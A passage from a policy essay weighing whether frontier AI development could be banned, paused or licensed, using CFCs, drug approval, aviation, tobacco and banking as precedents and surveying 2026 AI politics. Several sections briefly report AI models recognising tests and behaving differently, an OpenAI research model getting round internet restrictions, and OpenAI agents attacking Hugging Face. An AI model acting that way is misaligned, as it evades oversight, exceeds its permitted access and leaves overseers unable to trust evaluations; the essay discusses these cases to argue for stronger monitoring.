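| **Detection** | Air samples | Fuel samples | Anyone below can hear it | Hard unless someone announces a birth | Data centres are easy to find, but their work is hard to identify |
| **Proof of harm** | Strong by 1988 | Disputed for decades, then measured in blood | Immediate | Few cases | Small incidents so far; a catastrophe is a prediction |
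| **Market** | About 2% of the largest producer's revenue | Small beside the oil and car industries | Doubtful | Tiny so far | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year in investment |

Doctors knew lead was a poison fifty years before the EPA acted, so proof of harm was not enough by itself. The two bans that held despite real profits, on CFCs and leaded petrol, also had a substitute that large companies could sell. DuPont and the carmakers still wanted to make money, and they came to support the rules, or at least stopped fighting them, when the rules began to suit their business.

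Frontier AI has few producers and even fewer suppliers, which should make a ban easier. Nielsen points to ASML, a Dutch company with an effective monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, and thinks a competitor might need well over a decade to catch up. The United States has already used that monopoly to restrict sales to China.

CFCs and frontier AI differ most in the size of their markets. The four largest technology companies plan to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects this year, roughly 400 times DuPont's inflation-adjusted annual CFC sales. CFCs made up only 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could survive without them. Alphabet and Microsoft could also survive a halt to frontier training, though at great cost, but Anthropic and OpenAI have little other business to fall back on.

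Lead poisons people near the road and a sonic boom disturbs people under the flight path, so a country could protect its own citizens with a ban without waiting for others. An AI catastrophe, like the loss of ozone, could reach people in countries that had banned the technology. CFCs are therefore the closer precedent for an international agreement on AI, and controlling them required a treaty with trade restrictions. Under an equivalent AI treaty, members would refuse to sell chips to non-members and refuse to buy AI services from them.

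### The failures that a list of successes leaves out

Four cases chosen because they are famous cannot show how often bans work. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, has made a more systematic search. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for technologies from which somebody could have expected to gain substantially, but which they gave up because of harm that would not directly affect them. It has investigated three:

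- **Geoengineering.** Cooling the planet by spreading particles in the upper atmosphere might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power.** Italy banned it, and safety rules in the United States raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold.
- **Human challenge trials.** Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought forward Covid vaccines by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but ethical rules discouraged it.

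AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs and human genetic engineering as further possible cases that it has not investigated.

These examples refute the idea that people always pursue a valuable technology. But the project collects only technologies that people resisted, so it cannot give a success rate. Ten bans that held would be impressive out of twelve attempts but discouraging out of a hundred. A reader of *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (Heninger, 2023) made this objection to its list of technologies that societies had stopped, and suggested that bans tend to fail on things people can make secretly with few resources. Alcohol during American Prohibition and illegal drugs fit that description well. So does strong encryption software, which spread around the world in the 1990s despite American export controls.

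AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises a more important doubt about whether anyone in these cases was really tempted. Cooling the planet might be worth trillions to humanity, but no company could collect that money. A vaccine maker would not have earned much more by finishing a month earlier. Judged by what companies could earn, supersonic flight was a weak temptation and embryo editing has only recently become one. Of the four bans, those on CFCs and leaded petrol are the real tests, because companies were already making money from both products. AI companies are already making money too, and AI Impacts expects them to capture more of the value they create than the owners of nuclear plants could.

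AI Impacts also found reasons a ban can last. Officials take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but get little credit if it goes well, so they tend to refuse. Memorable accidents sustain opposition for decades. A restricted technology also improves more slowly. Builders normally learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it, but after about 1970 there were too few new nuclear plants for this to happen. AI Impacts is unsure how far this would apply to AI, since a company might develop a dangerous model without releasing it. But sales pay for much of the training, so restricting them would probably slow development at least somewhat.

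Heninger, who did the research for AI Impacts, adds that innovation in most industries happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, it usually does not reappear in another country. But AI already has a second strong cluster in China, so innovation would continue there if regulation destroyed the American one. Heninger also thinks preventing an invention is much easier than stopping it from spreading, because people who copy it already know it works. This reasoning supports a ban on superintelligence, which nobody has built, more than a ban on today's models.

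### How much leakage a ban could tolerate

Past bans could work despite some failures because the harm from most technologies grows with the amount in use. Twice as much CFC did roughly twice as much damage, so a ban that stopped 95% of production prevented most of the harm. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a ban as successful as the restrictions on nuclear power would not be enough.

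How far this weakens the case for a ban depends on how likely each dangerous system is to cause a catastrophe. Suppose ten developers would each build one, and each system has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 26%. If nine of the developers obey a ban, it falls to 3%, so the ban removes most of the risk even though one developer breaks it. If instead any such system would certainly cause a catastrophe, the same ban would at most delay it until the tenth developer finished. Bostrom's warning about a single breach is decisive only if each system's chance of causing a catastrophe is close to 100%.

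Banned AI training would be harder to detect than CFCs, which scientists can find by sampling the air thousands of miles away. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine. Inspectors would probably need access to the building or to records from the chips.

### Whether narrower AI could be the substitute

CFCs and leaded petrol had replacements that did nearly the same job. The nearest equivalent for AI might be narrower systems, which do one kind of task extremely well but cannot act as general-purpose workers. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay against building AGI, notes that some of the most capable systems are already narrow, including those that recognise speech, play games or make scientific predictions. They need far less computing power than the largest general models. The essay predicts that such tools will speed up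 progress in other useful technologies without AGI.

That argument is convincing for parts of science. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, helped its makers win a Nobel Prize in 2024, and a biologist who needs a protein's shape does not need a model that can also write contracts. But much of the money in AI comes from systems that can do many kinds of work. A company that wants software to take over an employee's varied work would not accept a collection of separate tools as a close substitute, and investors expect the largest returns from that market.

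For many customers, existing general models are a more realistic substitute. Under a cap on new capabilities, companies could keep selling these models, make them cheaper and more reliable, and adapt them to particular jobs. Customers would lose little at first but more as they ran out of new uses for them.

The AI companies would still have a much weaker reason to accept a cap than DuPont had to accept its ban. DuPont moved from a cheap commodity to more expensive products that few rivals could make. A cap on AI would push the leading companies the other way, from new models they can sell at a premium to older ones that Chinese and open-weight developers can match within months. They might support a cap if it also protected them from those competitors, or if governments paid well for safer systems. Otherwise they would have good commercial reasons to keep fighting it.

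## Can licensing make safety a condition of profit?

AI companies might accept licensing more readily than a ban, because a licence lets them sell a product once a regulator accepts the evidence that it is safe. They pay for that evidence because they want the sales. Governments have regulated medicines and aircraft this way for decades, and the companies that make them still seek profit.

Suppose a product would earn its maker $1 billion but has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in which case lawsuits would cost the company $500 million. A test that would reveal the danger costs $100 million. Without a licensing law, the company has no reason to pay for the test, because it would still earn $500 million from a product it knew to be dangerous. If the law forbids sales until the product passes, the test is easily worth $100 million, because it gives the company a 90% chance of earning $1 billion.

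The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) draws a similar contrast between the drug industry and AI. Drug companies have a strong reason to obey the law because they cannot enter the market without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while large technology companies can often treat fines as a budgeted expense.

A licensing law also requires makers to show that a product is safe before they sell it, so a product whose safety is unknown stays off the market. Leaded petrol faced no such requirement, and it went back on sale in 1926 because a committee found no good grounds for a ban.

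But a company that needs a licence makes its money by passing the regulator's test. If it is cheaper to make a product look safe than to make it safe, the company has a financial incentive to pass the test without making the product safe.

### Two disasters and two drug laws

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S. E. Massengill, dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture as a medicine. It had tested the flavour but not the safety, and no law required a safety test. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The next year Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, and gave the agency at most 180 days to refuse.

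The second disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe deformities. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking for better evidence. But the company that wanted to sell it there had already sent it to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on their patients.

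The scandal helped to pass a 1962 law that grew out of a Senate investigation into a different problem. Peltzman (1973) recounts in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that a committee had been examining since 1959 whether companies were selling expensive new drugs that hardly worked. The law required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline, and let the agency stop or change a company's trials on people.

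An article from the Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian think tank, quotes two drug researchers who believe that the 1962 rules would not have kept thalidomide off the market. They may be right that the animal tests of the time would have missed the danger. But the rules also controlled drug trials, through which thalidomide had reached American patients.

### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

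A new drug in the United States now normally goes through these steps:

1. The company tests it in the laboratory and on animals.
2. It sends the FDA a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to object.
3. In phase 1, usually 20 to 100 people take the drug so that researchers can find a safe dose.
4. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, to see whether it seems to work.
5. In phase 3, researchers typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients.
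6. The FDA reviews the results and decides whether the company may sell the drug and what it may claim.
7. The company and the agency watch for rarer side effects after sales begin.

About 8% of drugs that enter clinical trials are eventually approved, based on success rates at each stage between 2011 and 2020. About 52% of drugs passed phase 1, 29% of those passed phase 2, and 58% of those passed phase 3. The FDA then approved 91% of the drugs submitted to it. Estimates of the average cost of developing a successful drug, including spending on failures, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion.

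Of every 100 drugs that enter human trials, about 91 fail before the company asks for approval, and the FDA turns down only about one. Companies therefore drop nearly all the failures themselves, often because of evidence they would have had much less reason to pay for if the law didn't require approval.

### What the 1962 law cost

Peltzman, an economist, argued that requiring this evidence did patients more harm than good. American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman modelled how many they would have introduced without the law, based mainly on the number of prescriptions pharmacies sold and spending on doctors. The model predicted 41 a year, so he blamed the law for the whole decline. He estimated that patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they gained from avoiding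 useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drugs. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976) reported that his findings also put the cost of preventable sickness and death at $300 million to $400 million a year.

The FDA and others replied that scientists had run out of easy discoveries. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's model accounts for that drop and predicts a recovery, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. His comparison with Britain is more persuasive, because the United States introduced 13% more new drugs than Britain in 1960–61 but only about half as many from 1966 to 1971.

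His estimate of the benefits is weaker. The 1973 paper does not cover drug safety, though he discusses it in a longer study. By 1984, an FDA review of 3,443 drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 had found 1,051 ineffective. Patients could not easily have discovered this themselves. Marc Law, an economist who has written a history of food and drug regulation, explains that buyers may be unable to tell whether a seller has cheated them, in which case market forces do little to prevent cheating.

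Delay can still be very harmful. *Peltzman Revisited*, which applies the same approach to recent policy, finds that the accelerated approval of Covid vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Peltzman was probably right that the 1962 law held back many new drugs, but he did not show that patients were worse off overall.

If Peltzman was right about the size of the effect, his finding weakens the futility argument, because the law he criticized as too restrictive cut the industry's new products by about 60%. It also stayed in force for decades, although the companies it restricted remained very profitable.

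### A licensed drug that did great harm

In December 1995 the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release opioid painkiller from Purdue Pharma. The trials measured pain relief, and none had tested whether slow release discouraged abuse. The FDA still let Purdue write on the label that slow release "is believed to reduce the abuse liability" of the drug. Purdue's sales staff told doctors that addiction was rare, and sales grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000. Users soon learned to crush the tablets and take the whole dose at once.

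The FDA removed the sentence in 2001. By then, the official who had overseen the approval had gone to work for Purdue. Purdue pleaded guilty in 2007 to misleading the public about OxyContin's risks, and in 2020 to further federal crimes. Almost 247,000 Americans died of overdoses involving prescription opioids between 1999 and 2019, though OxyContin was only one of these drugs.

The FDA had judged how the drug worked in patients who took it as directed, but much of the harm came from aggressive marketing and from people taking it in other ways. A licence for an AI model would have the same weakness if officials tested the model once and then ignored how the company sold it and what customers did with it.

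### How flying became safer

In the 1920s, fear of crashes kept customers away, and the aircraft industry lobbied for the 1926 law that made the US government responsible for licensing aircraft and pilots. Today the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of an airliner, the factory's production system and each finished aircraft. Certifying a completely new design takes five to nine years.

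Two other institutions help the industry learn from its mistakes. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents to find their causes but does not write the rules, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. Courts cannot use its conclusions in lawsuits for damages.

The other institution grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report such mistakes to NASA, which removes their names and passes on the lessons. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally does not penalize the pilot.

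Worldwide, a passenger's chance of dying on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to about 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Better engines, radar and simulators account for some of the drop, so nobody can say exactly how much is due to regulation. But competition did not prevent the improvement. In 1978 Congress let American airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. They began to compete much harder on price, but the safety rules stayed in force and flying kept getting safer.

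### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, is the most detailed official account.

The aircraft's larger new engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

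Boeing was under heavy pressure to compete with a new Airbus model. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing at least $200 million, and almost $400 million if Southwest bought them all. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful. Within hours it asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know that MCAS had become more powerful.

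The FAA had also authorized Boeing employees to do much of its checking on its behalf. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result "catastrophic". Official guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four of the authorized employees knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized employees who answered said they felt undue pressure.

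In 2018, Ed Pierson, a plant supervisor at Boeing, urged the company to stop production over safety problems, as the military would have done. He said a manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization".

Other inquiries agreed with much of this. A review by ten aviation authorities found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, and the National Transportation Safety Board faulted Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. Indonesian investigators also blamed poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. A panel set up by the US transport secretary was more favourable to the regulator. It found the certification system effective and defended delegation, which gives the FAA expertise it could not easily hire.

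The FAA also failed after the first crash. It estimated that without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but left the aircraft in service. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, once China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

The MAX shows that commercial pressure can defeat a licence, but not that licences are useless. Even in 2018–22, which includes both crashes, flying was about 39 times safer than in 1968–77. The 20-month grounding and its consequences cost Boeing more than $20 billion, at least 50 times what it stood to lose on the Southwest contract. Boeing would have earned far more by being careful, but inside the company the rewards favoured speed. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the chief project engineer received stock options for keeping to the schedule.

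Congress tightened the rules for delegated employees in December 2020. When a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped production at 38 aircraft a month and kept the cap until October 2025. The FAA therefore limited the output of one of America's largest exporters for more than a year and a half, while Boeing still had shareholders and still competed with Airbus.

### Aviation-style testing for AI

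Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants similar rules for AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design them badly. Under his proposal, outside testers would have to assess models above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable. The testers could be officials or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

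The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Each would publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it. To stop companies from shopping for a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common fund could pay them. These safeguards address the conflict of interest that Boeing's delegated employees faced, and the experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat suggests they would help.

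The framework's enforcement options are weaker than a drug licence. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. Under Anthropic's main option, a company could release a model and publish its test results at the same time, and the agency would have to find a violation before it could act. In some versions, the agency would also have to go to court and could not rely on its own assessment of the risk. If a company can earn money before anyone accepts its evidence, it has less reason to produce good evidence. OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, is weaker still because its evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

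Senate negotiators have considered letting the federal government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge those decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, in September, they were still arguing over who should test the models.

The US government has already shown that it can keep a model off the market. On 12 June, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Fudan University, *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework*, 2026). Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everyone. Fable returned weeks later with tighter restrictions, after private talks with the White House. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*,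 calls this "a licensing system in disguise", with no public standard for what makes a model safe enough. Londoño opposes an FDA for AI, but argues that one would at least have to give reasons and hear appeals.

Published standards matter for safety as well as fairness. A company that knows which test it must pass will spend money on passing it, but if approval depends on private negotiation, it will get a better return from lobbying.

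### Learning from small accidents

Aviation became safe partly because each crash did limited damage, and investigators could find the cause and prevent the next one. An AI catastrophe might leave no such opportunity, so a regulator could not wait for an accident to reveal a flaw.

Small AI incidents are already common enough to learn from, as OpenAI's containment failures showed. Protected reporting of near misses is therefore probably the part of aviation regulation that would transfer best to AI. The United crew's near miss in 1974 hurt nobody, but it was the kind of event TWA's pilots needed to hear about. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical incidents to the government within 15 days, but it defines these narrowly. Losing control of a model would not count by itself unless it caused death or injury. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face hurt nobody,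 so OpenAI might not have had to report it unless the agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

### What a test can establish

A drug trial is designed to answer a narrow question, such as whether patients with one disease live longer if they take one pill. Even so, it can miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, then by the usual statistical standard the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

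The same arithmetic is much less reassuring for AI. If a model completes a million test tasks without doing anything dangerous, its true failure rate could still be 3 in a million. At a billion tasks a day, it could fail 3,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones, which is doubtful for a model that people use for almost everything. Testers can define some dangers fairly well, such as a model helping a beginner make a known pathogen. Loss of control is much harder to define, because nobody has a complete list of the ways it could happen.

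AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen did this on purpose, but an AI model could pass a test in the same way without its developers intending it.

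Models could already recognise many tests in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues showed several models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Anthropic found that year that Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved somewhat more often when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. Regulators caught Volkswagen because independent researchers measured its cars on the road. AI regulators would likewise need records of how models behave in ordinary use, as well as test results.

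Speed is another difficulty. Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and wants medical regulators to move faster. An AI licence that took that long would in effect pause new models for years. One that took a few weeks would leave little time to find subtle faults, and the company might replace the model within months anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024), a design for licensing frontier AI, supports licensing but says governments must do some of the preparatory work first.

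### Work that a sales licence does not reach

Requiring a licence to sell a model gives a company no reason to be careful with models it doesn't sell. The OpenAI model that got round its internet restrictions in September was a research model. Companies can profit from a dangerous model without selling it, because they use unreleased models to write code and speed up their own research.

Drug regulation had the same gap until 1962, when Congress responded to the thalidomide samples by letting the FDA control trials as well as sales. Anthropic's framework would partly close this gap for AI by requiring companies to cover their riskiest internal models in their risk reports, but it doesn't list any power to stop a training run. Markus Anderljung and colleagues, in a passage that the AI Now Institute quotes, suggest requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely "and potentially to develop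 it as well".

The Ban Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would require a permit for work on advanced AI. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide what counted as advanced and have full access to the companies' data centres. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. The permit could prevent accidents that happen before a sale, but it would give officials much more power over research, and foreign developers would not need one.

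A sales licence has an advantage here because it applies to anyone who wants American customers. Peltzman noted that American drug law also affected British companies, which sometimes dropped a drug if getting it into the United States cost too much. A Chinese company that wanted to sell AI services to American businesses would likewise need a licence. Open-weight models would be harder to control. The government could forbid American companies from selling services based on an unlicensed model, but it would struggle to stop people from running their own copies.

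## Can governments regulate an industry this rich?

A licence or a pause protects people only while the government is willing to enforce it. Critics say AI companies are rich enough to destroy that willingness. Tobacco companies and banks have delayed strict rules for decades or weakened them later, but neither industry escaped regulation for good. AI companies have so far won less in American politics than their wealth would suggest.

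### How profits become political power

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because politicians need votes and money and an industry with a lot at stake will supply both. Suppose a rule would save 100 million people $10 a year each and cost five companies $200 million a year each. Each side has $1 billion a year at stake, but few people will spend an evening studying a rule to save $10, while each company can easily justify hiring a team to stop it. The likely result is regulatory capture, in which an industry controls or heavily influences its own regulator.

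Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the 1930s. States tended to allow heavier lorries where farmers owned more of them, and where railways carried freight over distances too long for lorries to compete. He also noted that the federal airline regulator had not allowed a single new major airline since 1938. But Congress ended that protection in 1978, against the wishes of most airlines, so regulatory capture is not always permanent.

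The political scientist Charles Lindblom described how companies can have power over governments without lobbying. In a market economy, companies decide how much to invest and how many people to employ. If a new rule makes investment less profitable, they invest less. Unemployment rises and voters blame the government, so officials who see this coming abandon the rule before anyone asks them to.

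Together, these two theories make a much better case that a pause would be futile than complaints about corrupt politicians do. AI companies could spend heavily to weaken a pause. Even if they spent nothing, a pause would reduce investment, so officials would face falling share prices and cancelled construction almost at once. Voters wouldn't see its main benefit, which would be avoiding a catastrophe. A single repeal would also let the companies restart the work, so supporters would have to defend the pause every year.

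### Tobacco

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States linked smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies responded in 1954 with an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to help investigate, and for decades they paid for research that kept the question open. In 1964 the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) then planned to require strong warnings on packets and in advertisements. Congress instead passed a weaker law that put a mild warning on packets and barred the FTC and the states from requiring any health warning in advertisements until mid-1969.

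Congress took cigarette advertising off television and radio in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration did not gain authority over tobacco until 2009, 59 years after the first strong studies linking smoking to lung cancer.

Smoking nevertheless fell from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. Taxes, indoor smoking bans, lawsuits and better public knowledge all contributed, and most of the decline came before 2009. Many of the indoor bans began in towns and cities, where the industry was weakest. Victor Crawford, a former tobacco lobbyist, said in 1995 that the companies could never win at the local level, so their first priority was to get higher levels of government to override local laws.

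Theodore Holford and his colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control had prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States since 1964, while smoking had still caused 17.7 million. On those figures, tobacco control prevented about 31% of the early deaths that smoking would otherwise have caused. The cigarette companies remained very profitable and used their money to delay regulation for decades. The delay did terrible harm, but the companies' wealth did not make regulation futile.

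### Finance

Banks resemble AI companies more closely, because governments depend on them to keep the economy running. In 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed a small US regulator, proposed examining the fast-growing market in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve opposed her. Congress repealed the main Depression-era limits on combining ordinary and investment banking in 1999, and exempted most derivatives from regulation in 2000. Economists disagree about how much these changes contributed to the 2008 crisis, but the government had to rescue the insurer AIG because of its losses on lightly regulated derivatives.

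International Monetary Fund economists Deniz Igan, Prachi Mishra and Thierry Tressel found that lenders that lobbied on mortgage rules before the 2008 financial crisis took more risks than other lenders, and that their shares did worse during it. So the companies that most wanted loose rules were among those most likely to misuse them.

After the crisis, Congress and international regulators made banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. At the largest American banks, it rose from about 5.5% of risk-weighted assets in early 2009 to about 12% in 2016. Then the banks began to win concessions:

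- In 2014 Congress repealed a limit on banks' derivatives trading. The repeal was a few lines in a huge spending bill, and Citigroup's lobbyists had helped to write an earlier version.
- In 2018 Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, failed in 2023 with about $210 billion.
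- In 2023 regulators proposed raising capital requirements for the very largest banks by about 19%. After a fierce campaign by the banks, they cut the planned increase to 9%.

Even after these concessions, the largest banks hold about twice as much capital relative to their risks as they did in early 2009. However, Congress passed the strict rules only after a disaster, and waiting for one would be too late for the worst dangers of AI.

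### AI money in the 2026 elections

Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (February 2026) described a plan by AI leaders to fill Congress with supporters of light regulation. The plan followed the cryptocurrency industry's approach in 2024, which was to build a huge fund, reward friends in both parties and frighten everyone else. The crypto industry used super PACs, which are political committees that can spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates.

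The AI industry's money did not all go to one side. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, describes three groups of donors:

| Group | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | One light national law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
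| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | To make AI money a liability for candidates | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |

One tracker puts total spending at $72.3 million, with $44.4 million from groups that want stronger rules and $27.9 million from their opponents. Another counts $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). These figures contradict, for this election, the futility argument's premise that the companies can outspend a rule's defenders. But much of the money for stronger rules came from Anthropic and its staff, so supporters of a rule that Anthropic opposes may not be able to count on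 it.

The most expensive fight was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. After that, the industry became more cautious. By late October, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's (2026) calculation in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

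A high win rate can be misleading, because a super PAC can back candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows that the main cryptocurrency group won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Most of Leading the Future's wins were also in safe seats.

The defeats are not clear evidence that voters punished AI money, because Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the Democratic wave, since most of the 11 defeated targets were Republicans. In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. The local results are clearer, with voters going against data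 centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

The companies could also have spent far more. All the AI super PACs together spent less than the four largest technology companies plan to invest in an average hour of 2026. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent and is preparing for 2028. A modest amount of money failed in a bad year for the industry's allies, so the election doesn't show that political spending cannot work.

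### Who may write the rules

AI companies have fought hardest for federal pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. They say 50 sets of rules would slow development and help China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

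A strong national rule can be better than 50 state rules. But if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place, companies get much the same benefit as the tobacco industry got in 1965. The Senate rejected one such attempt in July 2025, voting 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to pre-empt state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where they conflicted. None of these measures is a statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes EPIC's view that neither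 the president nor the FTC has the power to pre-empt state law.

Pressure can work even without that power. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then faced lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and from the Justice Department. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a weaker one that relies mainly on notices to the public. In Utah, a bill on frontier AI died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". But its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then defeated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the trade group had asked for a veto.

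The most important state laws come from California and New York, and both are weaker than bills their legislatures first passed. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required developers to take safety measures before training a large model and to be able to shut it down. In 2025 he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who report dangers. New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

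At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A $1 million fine cannot outweigh the profit from a successful model, so these laws work mainly by informing the public, and they do not let officials stop anyone from training a model.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
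| Colorado's AI law | Replaced in May by a weaker law |
| Connecticut's AI law | Signed over industry opposition |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Not yet passed; sponsors disagree less over safety reports than over what states may add |
| EU rules for high-risk uses | Delayed until December 2027 and August 2028 |

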